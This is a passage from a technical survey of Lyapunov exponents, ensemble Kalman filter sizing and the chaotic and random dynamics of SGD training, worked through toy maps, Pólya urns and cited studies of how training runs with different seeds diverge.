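1. Errors in directions with negative exponents die out on their own. After many rounds of forecasting and correction, nearly all the remaining uncertainty therefore lies in the unstable directions (positive exponents) and the neutral ones (zero exponents). Call their total number n₀.
2. The ensemble represents uncertainty only in directions in which its members differ. N members have N deviations from their mean, but these add up to zero, so they span at most N − 1 directions.
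3. The filter can correct the estimate only in those directions. If N − 1 is less than n₀, it misses at least one direction in which errors do not die out. An error in a missed unstable direction grows until the estimate is useless, a failure called filter divergence. Artificially widening the ensemble's spread (inflation) doesn't help, because it adds no new directions.
4. The ensemble therefore needs at least n₀ + 1 members.

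*Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace* (Bocquet, Gurumoorthy and colleagues, 2016) proved that in linear models without random noise, the uncertainty collapses in this way even when the ensemble initially covers only some of the directions. *Four-dimensional ensemble variational data assimilation and the unstable subspace* (Bocquet and Carrassi, 2017) found that the collapse is only approximate in a nonlinear model, and that the approximation is closer when observations are more accurate or more frequent.

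The threshold can still be sharp. Carrassi and colleagues tested a 20-variable model of the atmosphere with three positive Lyapunov exponents and one equal to zero. The estimate's error fell abruptly when the ensemble reached five members, and adding more members did not reduce it further.

The number of runs needed depends on how many unstable directions the system has, not on how fast errors grow. Takeda and Miyoshi (2026), in *Noise-scaled accuracy of the ensemble Kalman filter with an instability-based minimum ensemble*, ran a standard 40-variable test model at two strengths of forcing. With weaker forcing, the model had 13 positive exponents, the largest 1.67, and the filter needed 14 members. With stronger forcing, it had 15 positive exponents, the largest 3.82, and the filter needed 16. The growth rate more than doubled, but the minimum rose by only two, although they had to supply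 observations 2.5 times as often to compensate for the faster growth. (Their minimum leaves out the neutral direction because they define success by what happens over long times with very small observation errors.) *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026), a study of simulated convection, likewise uses the Lyapunov time to guide how often to use observations and the number of non-negative exponents to guide the ensemble size, which was 10,000.

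Slowly decaying errors and random noise can both raise the minimum number of ensemble members. In a coupled model of ocean and atmosphere, Carrassi and colleagues counted six non-negative exponents and ten that were only just negative. Seven members should have been enough, but the filter kept improving up to about 15 because errors in the nearly neutral directions died out so slowly. Random noise keeps adding errors in directions that are stable on average but have short bursts of growth. In a ten-variable example, the variance of the uncorrected error in one such direction averaged about 800 times the variance that the noise added at each step. Random mini-batches also add new noise at every training step, so a count of positive exponents would be a doubtful guide even to tracking a training run.

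Localisation reduces the number of members needed. It updates each region using mainly nearby observations, so the members need to span only that region's unstable directions, as Hunt, Kostelich and Szunyogh (2007) explain in *Efficient Data Assimilation for Spatiotemporal Chaos*. *A Continuous-Time Ensemble Kalman-Bucy Smoother for Causal Inference and Model Discovery* (2026) tests a method that also uses later observations to improve earlier estimates. On a model with 14 unstable and neutral directions, the method needed about 31 members without localisation and only five with it. Cheng, Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek (2026), in *Time-Uniform Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters With Localization*, proved that for linear systems made of weakly connected regions, the necessary ensemble size grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions. However, neglecting the connections between regions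 introduces a bias. Localisation helps to explain how weather centres manage with around 100 members for a billion variables.

A filter follows one true trajectory and must be able to correct every growing error, so one missing direction can ruin it. Averaging a score over independent runs, such as estimating a recipe's average refusal rate from several seeds, requires no such correction. Each run adds one value of the score, and the error of the average shrinks as σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across runs and n is the number of runs, however many unstable directions the system has.

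The two answers can be far apart, as they are for the logistic map. It has one positive exponent, so the filtering rule gives a minimum of two members. But x has a variance of 1/8 across unrelated trajectories, so estimating its average with a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,250 trajectories. The same estimate for the angle-tripling map also takes 1,250, despite that map's larger exponent.

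## Does the theory still apply when training is random?

Two training runs with different seeds get different mini-batches at every step, but a Lyapunov exponent describes only how fast a small difference in the starting point grows or shrinks.

Mathematicians describe noisy processes like this as random dynamical systems. Let ω be the complete list of random choices in a run, which for SGD is the ordered list of mini-batches. The exponent is the average growth rate of a tiny gap between two runs that use the same ω. Chemnitz and colleagues use the Furstenberg–Kesten theorem to show that the exponent, which could in principle depend on ω, is the same for almost every ω at any set of weights that fits every training example exactly.

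Runs with different seeds have different ω's, so their separation is a different quantity. Splitting the variance of the final state shows how the two are related:

variance between all runs = average variance among runs that share ω + variance, from one ω to another, of the average run

The exponent applies only to the variance among runs that share ω. If all such runs merge, that variance disappears, but the variance caused by differences in ω remains and can be large.

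### Three toy systems

A simple example is the update x → 0.9x + ξ, where ξ is a fresh random number at each step, with mean zero and variance σ². This is SGD on the loss ½x² with a learning rate of 0.1, and ξ represents the mini-batch error. If two runs share their noise, ξ cancels in the difference between them, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step. The exponent is ln 0.9, or −0.105, and the gap halves every 6.6 steps.

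With independent noise the runs never merge. Let V be the variance of x across many runs. Each step multiplies x by 0.9, which multiplies V by 0.81, and then adds independent noise:

Vₜ₊₁ = 0.81 Vₜ + σ²

V stops changing when V = 0.81V + σ², which gives V = σ²/0.19, or about 5.3σ². The gap between two independent runs has twice this variance, so its standard deviation stays at about 3.2σ.

The noise strength σ affects the spread V but not the exponent. Doubling σ quadruples V, so an evaluator would need four times as many runs to estimate the average of x equally well. The exponent can also rise while the spread falls. If η is the learning rate and s² is the variance of the error in the gradient, then σ² = η²s², the exponent is ln(1 − η), and V = ηs²/(2 − η). Halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exponent from −0.105 to −0.051, so neighbouring runs merge more slowly, but V falls from 0.053s²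 to 0.026s². *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) derives the corresponding limits for SGD near a minimum in many dimensions, where the expected squared distance from the minimum also falls as the learning rate is reduced.

Suppose chance acts on the gap itself, doubling it or dividing it by four with equal probability at each step. The exponent is the average logarithm, ½(ln 2 + ln ¼) = −0.35, so a typical gap shrinks. But the mean squared gap grows by a factor of ½(2² + (¼)²) = 2.03 per step. After 20 steps, a typical gap has doubled ten times and been divided by four ten times, so it is 1/1,024 of its original size. The mean squared gap is 1.4 million times its original value, and 73% of it comes from the roughly one-in-a-million case in which the gap doubles at every step. A researcher who measured a hundred pairs of runs would almost certainly get a mean square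 far below the true one.

The variance between runs can grow even when the Lyapunov exponent is negative. The exponent describes how a typical pair of runs behaves, but variance averages squared differences, so it can depend almost entirely on rare, widely separated pairs that nobody has observed.

In a Pólya urn, lasting differences between urns arise without exponential growth. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with a new ball of the same colour. The fraction of red balls settles down, but to a different value in each urn, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n draws, the variance of the fraction across urns is (1/12)·n/(n + 2). This variance reaches 83% of its final value within 10 draws and 98% within 100. Differences from the early draws persist because later balls make up a smaller share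 of the urn and so change the fraction less.

Sharing the noise between two urns confirms that small differences don't grow on average. The urns hold the same number of balls but have slightly different fractions of red, x and y, with y larger. At each step, both urns use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each adds a red ball if the number is below its fraction. They add different colours with probability y − x, and the expected gap after the step is still exactly y − x. Yet the final fractions of urns with independent noise have a standard deviation of 0.29.

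The urn and the map x → 0.9x + ξ also differ in when noise matters most. In the map, the effect of each noise draw shrinks to 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps, so two runs that share only their last 50 draws end at nearly the same value. Two urns can remain far apart even if their last 50 draws are the same. If training resembles the urn, early batches contribute most to the differences between seeds.

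### Noise that merges runs and noise that separates them

In the map x → 0.9x + ξ, runs would merge even without noise, but sometimes noise causes the merging. For example, without noise, a ball rolls into one of two valleys, at −1 or +1, depending on which side it starts on. Flandoli, Gess and Scheutzow (2014), in *Synchronization by noise*, proved that random pushes of any strength make balls from all starting points merge, provided that the balls share the pushes. Sooner or later the pushes carry any two balls into the same valley, where the gap between them shrinks.

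Their result covers many systems that move downhill on a fixed landscape with constant noise, however many valleys there are. Training looks similar, and if the result applied to it, runs with shared noise would eventually converge regardless of their initial weights. This may take an extremely long time when the noise is weak, because the noise has to carry a ball between valleys. The theorem also assumes continuous time, which corresponds to an infinitely small learning rate, and equally strong noise everywhere, whereas mini-batch noise depends on the current weights. Even where the theorem holds, balls with independent pushes remain divided between the valleys, about half in each.

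Whether two runs merge can also depend on how we measure distance. In the continuous-time version of x → 0.9x + ξ, the gap between two runs with shared noise is exactly its starting value times e⁻ᵗ. Flandoli and colleagues show that relabelling the positions with a steep enough function makes the gap repeatedly exceed any bound, although it also keeps returning towards zero.

Noise can have the opposite effect and create chaos. For example, a point might circle steadily on a ring and return to it after any push inwards or outwards. Without noise, two points on the ring stay the same distance apart, so the largest exponent is zero. But if the speed of rotation depends on the distance from the centre, an effect called shear, a push can separate them. The same push moves points at slightly different angles to slightly different distances from the centre, so they rotate at different speeds and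 the gap between them stretches.

With weak noise and little shear, the exponent is negative. *Hopf bifurcation with additive noise* (2017) proved that all runs with the same noise then converge to a single moving point. It conjectured that strong shear makes the exponent positive, but could prove only that positive finite-time exponents exist. *Computer-assisted proof of shear-induced chaos in stochastically perturbed Hopf systems* (2021) gave a computer-assisted proof that the exponent can be positive. Chemnitz and Engel (2022), in *Positive Lyapunov Exponent in the Hopf Normal Form with Additive Noise*, proved that it is positive when shear is strong enough.

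Whether runs merge can depend on the strength of the noise. *Synchronization by degenerate noise* (2025) studies a noisy version of the Lorenz convection model in which runs merge under weak noise but not under strong noise. In the example in *Noise dependent synchronization of a degenerate SDE* (2016), merging also depends on how many directions the noise acts in. So the shape of the loss alone does not determine whether training runs with the same batches merge.

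The same-seed rerun by Chang and colleagues, in which only rounding errors differed, gives some evidence from a language model. If training behaved like x → 0.9x + ξ, the gap would have stayed about as small as those errors. If training instead neither stretched nor shrank differences, and every step added an independent error as large as the gap after step 1 (2.5 parts in a million), the gap would have reached about 0.07% of the weights' size after 69,369 steps, because independent errors add up in proportion to the square root of their number. The actual gap was about 2% by step 100, so training seems to have amplified the errors, though this comparison doesn't show whether the growth was exponential.

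### Which solutions SGD can settle in

Lyapunov exponents are an established theoretical tool for determining where SGD can stop. Suppose a network has more weights than training examples and can fit every example exactly. At such a solution, the gradient is zero for every mini-batch, so the noise disappears. Close to it, each step multiplies the displacement from the solution by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on that step's batch. H changes from batch to batch, so the displacement after many steps depends on a product of random matrices. The average logarithmic growth rate of that product is the solution's exponent, λ.

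Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, proved that if a solution's λ is negative, SGD has a positive probability of converging to solutions arbitrarily close to it. If λ is positive, the solution has a neighbourhood in which SGD has no chance of ending. The proof covers networks that predict a single number and train on one example at a time, and excludes certain exceptional solutions.

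With a single weight, λ is the average of ln|1 − ηh|, where h is the curvature on one batch, as Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, use an example with two losses, ½θ² and (3/2)θ², one of which SGD picks at random at each step. Both are zero at θ = 0. A step multiplies θ by either 1 − η or 1 − 3η, which gives a different limit on the learning rate for each notion of stability:

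| Quantity that must shrink | Learning rate must be below |
|---|---|
| Mean squared distance from the solution under SGD | 0.80 |
| Distance under gradient descent on the average loss | 1.00 |
| Typical distance under SGD (negative exponent) | 1.33 |

At learning rates between 0.80 and 1.33, the typical run converges while a few extreme runs make the mean squared distance grow without limit.

Meterez and colleagues found signs of this in a language model with 150 million weights. They replaced the loss around saved checkpoints with a quadratic approximation and trained on it at various learning rates and batch sizes, with ten data orders per setting. In theory, if the mean square is stable at one setting, it stays stable when both the learning rate and the batch size are halved. In some cases, however, halving both made training unstable. They infer that the exponent was negative in parts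 of training where the mean square was unstable. They removed the most extreme 1% of training sequences and froze part of the optimiser, so their results describe a simplified version of training.

Ziyin and colleagues apply the exponent to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the average loss still falls in some direction. Symmetries of the network, such as the freedom to swap two neurons, can create saddles at which the noise in the escape directions also vanishes. SGD may then converge to the saddle, although training is usually thought to escape saddles easily. The gap that doubles or shrinks by a factor of four behaves in the same way. Its average factor is 1.125, so gradient descent on the full data would move away from the saddle, but the typical SGD run moves towards it. The exponent shows this attraction, but mean squares don't, because at a saddle they fail to shrink for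 almost every starting point.

A negative exponent does not determine which reachable solution a run will find. In an example from Chemnitz and colleagues, the product of two weights must equal 1, so every point on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 is a perfect solution. With the loss ½(1 − θ₁θ₂)² and a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent can settle anywhere on the curve where θ₁² + θ₂² is below 4. Displacements across the curve shrink, but displacements along it stay the same size, so different runs stop at different points. In a large network that fits its data exactly, all such points give the same outputs on the training examples but can give different outputs on other inputs, including the prompts in a safety test.

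### Random attractors

If a network can't fit every example exactly, SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, describe where it goes. Fix the list of batches, imagine starting runs from every point in a large region in the distant past, and see where they are now. The set on which they have converged is the random attractor for that list. For x → 0.9x + ξ, it is a single point:

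ξₜ₋₁ + 0.9ξₜ₋₂ + 0.81ξₜ₋₃ + …

The position of this point varies between noise sequences with a variance of 5.3σ², which is the spread between independent runs found earlier. A chaotic system has an attractor larger than a single point. In a two-dimensional illustration, 600,000 points driven by the same noise collapse within 250 steps onto thin, folded filaments.

Tuci and colleagues measure the attractor's complexity with a quantity they call the sharpness dimension. A training step stretches small displacements in some directions and shrinks them in others. They take the logarithm of the largest stretch factor at the point of the attractor where it is greatest, then average it over batches to get λ₁. The second-largest factor gives λ₂ in the same way, and so on. The dimension is how many of these values can be added, starting with λ₁, before the total turns negative, plus a fraction for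 the next one.

They prove an upper limit on how much worse any point of the attractor can perform on new data than on its training data, and that limit rises with the dimension. The proof assumes a bounded loss, smooth updates, a unique attractor of finite extent, and long-run growth rates that are the same across the attractor. But cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, has no upper bound.

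These λ's describe single steps, so a positive λ₁ does not establish a positive Lyapunov exponent. Suppose each step either doubles a gap's horizontal part and quarters its vertical part, or does the reverse, with equal probability. Every step doubles one part, so λ₁ is ln 2, and the sharpness dimension is 1.5. But over many steps, each part is doubled about half the time and quartered the other half, so both Lyapunov exponents are about −0.35. All runs with shared noise therefore merge, and the attractor is a single point with dimension zero.

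In the experiments, the dimension helped predict how much worse a model did on new data than on its training data. For a digit classifier with 12,960 weights, trained at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the dimension tracked this difference better than several alternatives, while λ₁ alone had a weak negative correlation with the difference. For a classifier with 278,800 weights, a rival measure did slightly better than the dimension on one of two criteria. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on a small collection of text, the dimension was more informative than the largest curvature alone.

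They estimated the dimension from the curvature at saved weights rather than from the attractor itself. They also compared models trained with different settings rather than different seeds, so the results don't show that the dimension predicts variation between seeds. λ₁ alone performed poorly, which is another reason to doubt that a single rate can summarise training.

### Where real training departs from the theory

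Most developers lower the learning rate during training. The toy map can represent this if its factor of 0.9 is replaced with 1 − c/t, so that the pull towards zero weakens as the step number t rises. With shared noise, the gap then shrinks roughly like 1/tᶜ. This is a power law, so the Lyapunov exponent is exactly zero. More generally, steps with a tiny learning rate hardly stretch or shrink the gap, so a schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero also drives the long-run average stretching rate to zero. The infinite-time exponent is then zero regardless of what happened while the learning rate was high.

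Training also ends long before some differences could die out. Meterez and colleagues measured curvatures down to about a millionth of the largest, which was roughly 2/η with large batches. In a direction that flat, a difference shrinks by about two parts in a million per step. It would need about 500,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, but the large-batch run had fewer than 3,000.

Curvature changes during training. Quadratic approximations taken in the first half of a medium-batch run predicted the further fall in loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the training budget. An approximation taken at the 90% point stayed that accurate for the next 8.4%. An exponent that assumes fixed curvature therefore describes late training much better than early training, when neighbouring runs may already be separating.

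Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight and scales each step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Two runs with identical weights but different averages separate at the next step, so a complete calculation for a billion-weight model must follow about three billion coordinates. The scaling can also cause sudden jumps. When Meterez and colleagues froze the scaling, a rare token or a nearly inactive neuron could produce such a large step that nearly every setting became unstable, so they removed the most extreme sequences. Chemnitz and Engel doubt that a Lyapunov exponent at a solution would be meaningful for Adam, because the linear approximation holds only extremely close to the solution.

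Chemnitz and Engel's theorem does not cover language models. Cross-entropy never reaches zero with finite weights, so there are no exact solutions at which to calculate an exponent.

### Training with the noise held fixed

Measuring growth over a finite number of steps, instead of in the infinite-time limit, avoids many of these objections. Once every random choice is fixed, training is a known sequence of maps F₁, …, F_T, each acting on the weights and the optimiser's averages together. Where these maps are smooth, the product of their Jacobians along a run is well defined for any number of steps. The product doesn't require an invariant distribution, and it accounts for every change of learning rate. Its largest stretch factor, S, is the most that training can magnify a tiny difference, and (1/T)·ln S is a finite-time exponent. Experiments that slightly perturb a run, like those of Kwok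 and colleagues, can estimate this kind of growth without computing the Jacobians.

Such a number can show how far a rounding error will spread, or when in training a small nudge stops mattering, but it applies only to one run and one list of batches. For the gap that either doubles or shrinks to a quarter at each step, about 6% of noise sequences give a positive exponent over 20 steps, although the true exponent is −0.35. Chemnitz and Engel point out that, conversely, an unstable solution has a small probability of keeping a negative finite-time exponent for a long time. Estimating a rate for the whole training recipe therefore requires averaging over several seeds, though these runs could be short.

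Holding the noise fixed also removes the differences between batches that contribute to variation between seeds. In the map x → 0.9x + ξ, the finite-time exponent is −0.105 for every starting point, duration and noise sequence, so even an exact measurement of it gives no information about V. One long run of this map would be enough to estimate V, because over time it visits the same range of values that separate runs occupy at any one moment. But an urn settles near one fraction and stays there, so watching it for longer does not show how much that fraction varies between urns.

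## What drives neighbouring runs apart in small networks?

If two runs use the same batches, one gradient step changes a tiny gap between them in a way that depends only on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. Suppose one run has weights θ and the other θ + δ. The gradient at the second point is approximately ∇L(θ) + Hδ, where H is the Hessian, because second derivatives measure how the gradient changes from place to place. Each run subtracts η times its own gradient, so the gap after the step is

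δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ

The matrix I − ηH is the Jacobian of a gradient step. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature h, and the step multiplies a gap along one of them by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factors look like this:

| Curvature h | Factor 1 − 0.1h | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1 | grows by 10% |
| 0 | 1 | stays the same |
| 5 | 0.5 | halves |
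| 15 | −0.5 | halves and changes sign |
| 20 | −1 | keeps its size and changes sign |
| 25 | −1.5 | grows by 50% and changes sign |

The gap grows if the curvature is negative or above 2/η, which is 20 here. Where curvature is negative, the loss bends downwards as on a ridge, and runs on either side move apart. Above 2/η, the valley is so steep that each step overshoots the floor and lands higher on the opposite wall.

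Lowering the learning rate η hardly changes the total growth on a ridge, because halving η roughly halves the growth per step but the run needs about twice as many steps to travel the same distance. However, it does stop overshooting once 2/η exceeds the curvature.

### One loss, three learning rates

Both cases occur in the loss L(w) = ¼(w² − 1)². It has a single weight, with valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge at 0. Its curvature is 3w² − 1, which is −1 on the ridge and 2 at the bottom of each valley.

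With η = 0.1, a small gap near the ridge grows by 10% per step. Two runs that start at 0.001 and 0.002 reach a maximum distance of about 0.27 after about 65 steps, then merge as both settle at +1. Runs that start at −0.0005 and +0.0005 have the same initial gap and early growth rate, but they end 2 apart, in different valleys. The final distance depends on whether the ridge lies between the starting points, which can't be determined from the growth rate.

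With η = 1.1, the curvature at the bottom of the valley exceeds 2/η ≈ 1.82, so a run near +1 can't settle there and ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. The step from 1.12 doubles a small gap, but the step from 0.81 shrinks it to 9% of its size. Over two steps the gap shrinks to 18% of its original size, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative even though every second step stretches the gap.

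Chaos requires a still higher learning rate. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) found that as the rate rises, the two-step cycle gives way to cycles of four and then eight steps, and that from about η = 1.31 the run no longer settles into any cycle of 64 steps or fewer. At η = 2, substituting w = √2 sin φ shows that each step triples the angle φ. The exponent is therefore ln 3, or about 1.10 per step, as in the earlier angle-tripling map, and a typical run keeps moving through both valleys indefinitely.

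### Removing the directions that stretch

In *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (2022), Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf tested how these stretching directions affect learning. They trained two small image classifiers, one with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and one convolutional, on 16 × 16 pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. The paper lists 784 inputs for the first network, but pictures of that size have 256 pixels, so the network had about 15,900 or about 5,350 weights, depending on which input size is right. Because both networks were small, the team could compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian at every training step.

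They call a direction locally chaotic if a single step widens the gap between neighbouring runs along it. This is a weaker condition than chaos, as the run that alternates between 0.81 and 1.12 shows. During most of training, almost no curvature exceeded 2/η, so nearly all the stretching came from negative curvature.

They then deleted the part of each weight update that lay along the stretching directions. The networks got stuck at a much lower accuracy, and deleting only the directions of negative curvature had the same effect. Deleting all the directions of positive curvature did only slight harm. When they began the deletion after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, learning slowed from that point.

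Herrmann and colleagues conclude that locally chaotic dynamics are unavoidable if training is to work well. But the intervention stops the network from moving along these directions at all, so it can't separate the benefit of the movement from any benefit of the sensitivity. Negative curvature also means that the slope gets steeper as the weights move downhill, and much of the remaining improvement lies in these directions. The simplest reading is that useful progress and growing gaps between runs have a common cause, in which case a developer could not remove the instability without losing the progress.

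Over longer periods, the finite-time exponents started above zero and fell towards it, as one would expect if gaps between runs grow quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

To follow the gaps directly, they trained copies whose initial weights differed from the original's by a Euclidean distance of 0.1, in directions that the exponents marked as fast-growing, slow-growing or neither. The distance kept increasing after accuracy had levelled off. In the main experiments it reached about 1, compared with an expected 6.4 between two independently initialised networks. They fitted the later growth with

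distance = √(αt² + βt)

This formula describes a steady drift plus a random walk. A constant difference between the two runs' updates gives the αt² term in the squared distance, and independent random differences give the βt term. The random walk dominates until t = β/α, and the drift dominates after that. Neither term grows exponentially, so a Lyapunov exponent would not capture either one.

The fit is descriptive, with two adjustable constants, and covers a limited stretch of training. The random-walk term also assumes that the two runs have independent gradient errors, although the copies used the same seed. If they also used the same batches, most of those errors would cancel. The exponents can be trusted only so far as predictions, because the distances did not always follow the order they implied, and gaps smaller than 0.1 behaved more randomly, probably because of numerical error.

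Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024), in *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, studied a network with only nine weights and biases, at a learning rate of 0.00003. Overshooting at that rate would require a curvature above 66,000, so the growth they measured must come almost entirely from negative curvature. The largest exponent over a whole run was positive in 33% of networks with ReLU activations and 62% with tanh. These positive exponents don't establish lasting chaos, because the 733,333 steps add up to only 22 units of training time (steps multiplied by learning rate). A gap between runs that grew ninefold early on and then stopped growing would still give an exponent of 0.1 per unit.

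They also report that finite-time exponents, monitored during training, can predict a run's final loss. In the ReLU networks, the highest losses occurred only when the three largest exponents were all positive. This is some evidence that stretching rates can help predict outcomes, but the outcome here is poor training, which a developer can see from the loss itself.

### Exponents at large learning rates

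Exponential growth is clearest in experiments with full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses the whole training set. Each step is therefore one epoch (a full pass through the data), and training has no randomness after initialisation.

In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained a network of 83 weights and biases to tell three species of iris apart from four measurements. They changed each initial weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and tracked the gap between the original and altered networks, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. At a learning rate of 1, the gap grew exponentially with an average exponent of about 0.33 per step, doubling every 2.1 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, they found that the gap drifted irregularly and mostly upward but did not grow exponentially,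 whether the initial changes were as small as 10⁻¹⁴ or as large as 10⁻².

The contrast suggests that overshooting drives the runs apart. If the runs follow similar paths, negative curvature should produce similar total growth at both learning rates, but over 100 times as many steps at the lower one. Overshooting may not be the full explanation, because in a preliminary test on handwritten digits, Danovski and colleagues also saw exponential growth at a learning rate where the loss fell smoothly, with no visible sign of overshooting.

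The fitting rules favour positive exponents. The fit for each of 500 starting points used the time window in which an exponential fitted best, and the result was kept only if R² was above 0.9 and the exponent was above 0.05. About 90% of the starting points passed. If the other 10% had exponents of zero, the average would fall only to about 0.30, so the filter matters little. Choosing the best window is a bigger concern, because it selects the part of each curve that looks most exponential. The distances were also averaged over five perturbed copies before the logarithm was taken, which gives the fastest-growing copy the most weight.

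Jiménez-González and colleagues used the same approach in 2025 on a network with 50,890 weights and biases that classifies 60,000 images of handwritten digits. At η = 10, the gap grew exponentially for about 30 epochs before levelling off. The exponent averaged 0.68 per epoch over 50 starting points, so the gap nearly doubled each epoch. Over 30 epochs, this rate multiplies a gap by about 700 million, enough to turn changes of 10⁻⁸ into differences as large as the weights.

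This rate doesn't transfer to ordinary training, even for the same network. 0.68 is the rate per epoch, and each epoch here is one step, but with batches of 64 images it would be 938 steps. Comparing the rates of 0.33 and 0.68 doesn't show how chaos increases with network size either, because the two studies also differ in task, activation function and learning rate.

The share of starting points that passed the exponential test was zero at low learning rates, rose between about 1 and 10, and reached nearly 100% at about 7.5. Training was also fastest at about 7.5, where the network needed the fewest epochs to classify 90% of the test images correctly. At much higher learning rates, the network failed to learn. The researchers infer that a short chaotic phase helps the network search for good weights.

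Sensitivity may affect training speed, but the learning rate affects both. Larger steps make more progress per epoch until they become too large, so some intermediate learning rate would train fastest even if sensitivity had no effect. The match between sensitivity and training speed is also looser in some variants. With a sigmoid activation function, training was about equally fast over a broad range of learning rates and slowed only above about 30. Separating the two explanations would require changing the sensitivity while keeping the learning rate fixed.

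A follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), compresses the weights at each epoch into a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between epochs as well as possible. In one typical pair of runs at η = 10, the separation levelled off after 24 epochs, and fluctuations in the two accuracy curves stopped matching after about 20. Across starting points, these two times had a correlation of 0.69.

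They also trained 25 slightly perturbed copies of one network at each of many learning rates. The copies ended close together at learning rates below about 7.5 and increasingly far apart above that. This partly supports the second step of the proposal, because learning rates with reliably positive exponents also produced more scattered endpoints. However, a seed comparison holds the learning rate fixed. At η = 10, the typical spacing between endpoints varied from one starting point to another, and the researchers speculate that starting points with larger exponents have wider spacings. They did not test this relationship, which the proposal depends on.

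### Why curvature settles near 2/η

The threshold 2/η also appears in training that is not obviously chaotic. The largest curvature, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, is usually called *sharpness*. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that in full-batch training, sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η and then stays at or slightly above that value, a regime called the edge of stability. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods, even though one might expect gradient descent to fail once sharpness reaches 2/η.

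A feedback mechanism keeps training from blowing up. Farid presents a simplified version, due to Damian and colleagues, that involves the displacement q along the sharpest direction and the sharpness λ.

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ) qₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − c·qₜ²)

The constant α is the tendency of sharpness to rise during training, and c describes how strongly oscillations reduce it. While λ is below 2/η, oscillations die out and sharpness rises. Once λ passes 2/η, the oscillations grow until c·q² exceeds α, and sharpness falls. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why its final sharpness is close to 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) instead derives the threshold from a function of two consecutive points on the trajectory.

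Gaps between runs grow quickly only while the curvature is well above the threshold 2/η, and this phase can end on its own. In Farid's example, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² and η = 0.95, so the threshold is 2.11. A run that starts near (1.6, 0.4), where the curvature is 2.74, overshoots, and its loss rises tenfold within two steps. The overshooting also moves it along the valley to a flatter part, where it settles at a curvature of 2.01. Jiménez-González and colleagues saw a similar sequence in their digit classifier, whose sharpness settled near 2/η after the early phase of exponential growth.

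At the edge of stability, the measured exponents are close to zero. Farid trained a tiny language model (a single transformer block) with full batches at 56 learning rates from 0.02 to 4, and examined 26 successful runs in detail after training. In these runs, two to six curvatures were above 2/η at every step, and the largest exceeded it by 5% to 14%. A direction with curvature 10% above the threshold multiplies a perturbation by 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 at each step, which would give an exponent of 0.18 per step if the direction stayed the same. But the largest growth factor Farid measured over two steps was between 0.9998 and 1.019, an exponent of at most 0.009 per step.

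The discrepancy arose because the sharpest direction typically turned by 86 degrees from one step to the next, so a gap stretched by one step was no longer aligned with the direction the next step stretched most. Multiplying together each step's largest stretch factor would have overestimated the exponent about twentyfold. Sharpness is therefore a poor substitute for a Lyapunov exponent, even though 2/η is the correct threshold for a single step.

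### Randomness without random batches

Kong and Tao showed how far deterministic gradient descent can go in imitating SGD. Take the parabola ½x² and add ripples of the form ε sin(x/ε), where ε is tiny. The ripples are so shallow that they are invisible on a plot of the loss, but their slope, cos(x/ε), varies between −1 and 1. If η is much larger than ε, each step jumps over many ripples and lands at an essentially unpredictable point on one of them. The ripple's slope then acts like a random error in the gradient:

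x → (1 − η)x − η cos(x/ε)

For η = 0.1 this behaves like the earlier map x → 0.9x + ξ, although it contains no random numbers. Kong and Tao prove that if the deterministic map has a smooth long-run distribution, that distribution approaches the corresponding random map's as ε shrinks. The square of the cosine averages ½, so the variance of x is about 0.026.

Their formula for the Lyapunov exponent is λ ≈ ln(η/ε) + m, where m depends on the shape of the ripples and equals −ln 2 for a sine. With η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the exponent is 10.8, so a sufficiently small gap grows about 50,000-fold in a single step. Making the ripples a thousand times finer raises the exponent to 17.7 but leaves the variance at 0.026. As in the earlier toy systems, the exponent does not determine the spread between runs. Here the exponent depends on the finest detail of the loss, while the spread depends on the learning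 rate and the steepness of the ripples.

The proof of chaos covers losses with one weight, and the theory assumes that a smooth long-run distribution exists. Kong and Tao give counterexamples in which the only long-run distribution is a single point. Their intuition is that noise in the training data creates ripples in a real network's loss. As a test, they trained a network with 113 weights and biases to predict the sound made by aircraft wings. At a learning rate of 0.02, its weights kept fluctuating like a random process, but at 0.0005 they settled at a minimum.

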